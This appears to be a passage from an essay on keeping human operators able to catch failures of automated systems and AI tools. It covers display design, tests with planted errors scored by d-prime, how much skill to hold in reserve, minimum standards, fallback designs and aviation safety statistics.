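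Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, with alarms to detect failed alarms if necessary. She also relayed a suggestion that plants keep directly wired instruments for the main readings, so that operators would still have those readings if the computer displays failed.

An obvious failure can still be hard to handle, as the crew of Flight 447 found. A machine that shows its operators it is approaching its limits, as Norman wanted the autopilot on Flight 006 to do, gives them more time to respond than one that alerts them only when it stops working.

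In 2007, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display that continuously showed drivers how the gap to the car ahead was changing and how well their cruise control was performing. In the simulated car, the cruise control kept a distance from the car ahead but could brake only up to a limit. When the car ahead braked harder than that, drivers who had the display braked faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. In traffic, they also tended to switch the system off before it reached its limit.

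Making a display easier to see may do nothing to improve monitoring. In a 1997 experiment with 12 people, Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated monitoring task to the centre of the screen, but participants whose automatic routine had constant reliability still missed many of its failures. They could see the gauges but seem to have had no reason to study them. Seppelt and Lee's display probably helped because it showed drivers something they would soon have to act on.

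If a display shows the state of the plant so clearly that operators needn't think, they may respond quickly but learn less about the plant. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. Kerstholt and Passenier found that maritime students approached faults in a more structured way after entering readings themselves, which gives this concern some support.

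Designers of AI tools can add small steps that make people think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and her colleagues, measures of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chooses tools by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

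### Tests with planted errors

When real failures are too rare for an employer to measure how well people detect them, the employer can plant fake ones. Airport security agencies routinely use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then displays a message to the screener that each picture was a test.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search simulated luggage for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Two years later his group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people catch more rare targets afterwards.

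Bainbridge warned against one version of this idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. Telling people straight after each test that it was a test, as airport software does, should reduce the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. If managers punished misses instead, reviewers would have a reason to reject anything doubtful.

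A test therefore has to include sound work as well. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. Gan and Gan's measure of ability, *d′*, allows for this:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work rejected)

Here *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. Suppose reviewers working without their automated checker catch 50% of errors and reject 5% of sound work. Then *d′* is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645, and its square is 2.71.

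Suppose the checker, tested alone on the same cases, has a *d′* of 2.5, which squares to 6.25. In the model, the squares add if the two sources of evidence are independent and people use both fully. Reviewers with the checker should then have a squared *d′* of 8.96, which means catching 91% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If they just passed on the checker's verdict, they would catch only 80%. If they catch close to 80% in a test, they are probably deferring to the checker, or their own evidence overlaps with the checker's. The employer can also retest the checker alone on current work to see whether it has become worse.

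The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test. An employer who plants typing mistakes learns little about whether reviewers would notice a missing refund. The test should also use cases that people would face during a failure. If a checker fails because the work has changed, the reviewers will face unfamiliar cases, and a test on familiar ones would make them look more capable than they are.

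### How much skill to hold in reserve

Passing a test on the day the automation fails isn't enough if people's ability keeps falling before help arrives. Gan and Gan show how to allow for this. Suppose the organisation needs a capability of 1 throughout the failure, people lose 10% of their capability each period, and training that starts when the failure begins takes four periods to count. The people already there have to cover the first four periods:

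| Capability at the start | First period | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The starting stock shrinks by 10% three times, so it must be at least 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the required capability. More generally, if a share *q* remains after each period and training takes *L* periods, the organisation must start with 1/*q*^(*L* − 1) times the required capability.

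A longer delay requires much more spare skill. With ten periods instead of four, the organisation would need 2.58 times the requirement. It may be cheaper to shorten the delay, such as by paying an outside firm to send experts at short notice, than to keep that much spare skill. Training already under way also counts if it will finish in time. The organisation can hold less if the failure will be short, or if doing the work by hand during the failure keeps people's skills up.

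In Gan and Gan's simulations, the organisation with the medium checker had just enough trained skill to detect 50% of errors when the checker failed. Detection then improved only because new training took effect in the next period. If training had taken four periods to take effect, with the 15% loss per period that the model assumes, detection would have fallen to about 37.5% by the fourth period. To stay at 50%, the organisation would have needed about 4.0 units of trained skill instead of 2.46.

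Employers would find these quantities hard to measure. Training records can show how long people take to become competent, but measuring how quickly they lose that competence requires repeated tests, and a single test of ordinary size can't detect the loss over one period. Even with rough figures, an employer can use the calculation to identify a plan that amounts to retraining people after the failure has begun.

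### A minimum standard

The organisation also has to decide what level to require. It could choose the amount of practice that minimises the expected cost of practice and accidents combined, or it could set a minimum standard, such as detecting at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. These can lead to different amounts of practice, because the expected cost of accidents falls as checker failures become rarer, while the standard stays the same whether the checker fails every month or once a century.

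Suppose a refinery could spend $100,000 a year on practice that would prevent a $50 million accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected saving is $50,000 a year, so a company that minimises expected cost won't pay for the practice, but a minimum standard could require it.

One reason to accept that extra cost is that nobody knows whether the chance is really 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 200, the practice saves $250,000 a year. A minimum standard doesn't require an estimate of how often the automation will fail, which a company can rarely get from its own history. It also protects people who might be harmed and have no say in the company's calculation. However, a strict standard can use up money that would have prevented more harm elsewhere. Someone also still has to judge how much protection is worth its cost to set the standard at the right level.

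In Gan and Gan's example, the standard is fairly cheap. Requiring 50% detection during failures adds no cost for the organisations with the weak and medium checkers, because they already keep enough skill. It raises the cost for the organisation with the strong checker by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.203 for the medium checker, so an organisation able to choose could buy the strong checker, pay to maintain the required skill and still spend less.

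People can also meet a standard by being more cautious. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work during a failure, instead of 5%, its staff would catch 50.6% of errors at the start rather than 21.5%, with no extra skill. Somebody would have to deal with the sound work they rejected, which is feasible for an accounting firm that can delay its reports but much less so for a hospital with patients waiting.

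### Doing without the person

The organisation may not need a human fallback if a failure can do little harm. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes a 2026 proposal for very small reactors with built-in safety features, such as cooling that works without pumps. To qualify, a developer would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the edge of the site to no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. The reactor could hold at most 10 metric tons of fuel. The NRC also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, which is easier to justify when the design and the amount of fuel limit the damage.

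Larger plants can shut down automatically, as Bainbridge recommended wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The main drawback is false alarms, which stop production unnecessarily. To avoid them, a company may make the system slower to react, as Uber did with its one-second delay. Stopping is also not always safe. During the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped as a precaution, and some of them blocked the streets.

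A shutdown can give operators some practice if people still handle start-up. An operator who restarts a column twice a year gets two sessions of demanding manual work, although start-up is also a time when things go wrong.

If the process can't stop, a second automatic system could take over from the first. Suppose each system fails on 1 in 100 occasions when the plant needs it. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 occasion in 10,000. But if 5% of the first system's failures come from something that also disables the second, both fail on about 1 in 1,700. At Salem, both circuit breakers failed together twice. Two systems that share a power supply, a sensor or a piece of software may fail together much more often than independent systems would. Somebody also has to keep testing the second system, because it is rarely used.

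Designers can also reverse the roles, so that a person does the work and a machine is the fallback. In cars with automatic emergency braking, the driver steers and brakes as usual, and so gets as much practice as before. The car brakes by itself only when a collision is likely. Jessica Cicchino, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the car in front about half as often as similar cars without them. But a refinery whose controllers hold a temperature better than people can would lose that benefit if it went back to manual control.

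If none of these options works, the organisation can stop running the process or, as Bainbridge advised for some of those that can fail very quickly, never build it. Only this option is certain to prevent the accident, but it gives up everything the process would have produced.

### When automation is safer overall

A manager could object that this effort is unnecessary because automation with a weak fallback can still be safer than what it replaced. Air travel strongly supports the objection. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of nearly 40, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over the same decades, computers took over most of the flying and navigation, and trainers and regulators began to worry about pilots' manual skills.

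The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training also improved. Some of the safest additions, such as warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, automate monitoring and leave the flying to the pilot. But the figures do make it very hard to argue that weaker manual skills have outweighed the benefits of everything else.

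That objection settles the matter if the only choice is between the automated system and the old manual one, but there is usually a third option, which is to keep the automation and pay for practice. Suppose 1,000 refineries have 20 accidents a year under manual control, 6 with automation and unpractised operators, and 4 with automation and practised ones. The objection justifies automating, which cuts accidents from 20 to 6. Whether to pay for practice to cut them from 6 to 4 depends on what the practice costs, not on the comparison with manual control.

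The manager also needs enough data to know that the automated system is safer. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even very rare accidents show up in their records. If a single refinery has run for ten years without an accident, its manager can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3 accidents a year, or one every three years. The refinery might have had an equally good record under manual control.

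Past accidents are also a poor guide to a failure that affects many organisations at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and staff at some airports wrote out boarding passes by hand. An airline that loses its computers on an ordinary day can borrow people or systems from other organisations, but that morning many of those organisations were working by hand too.
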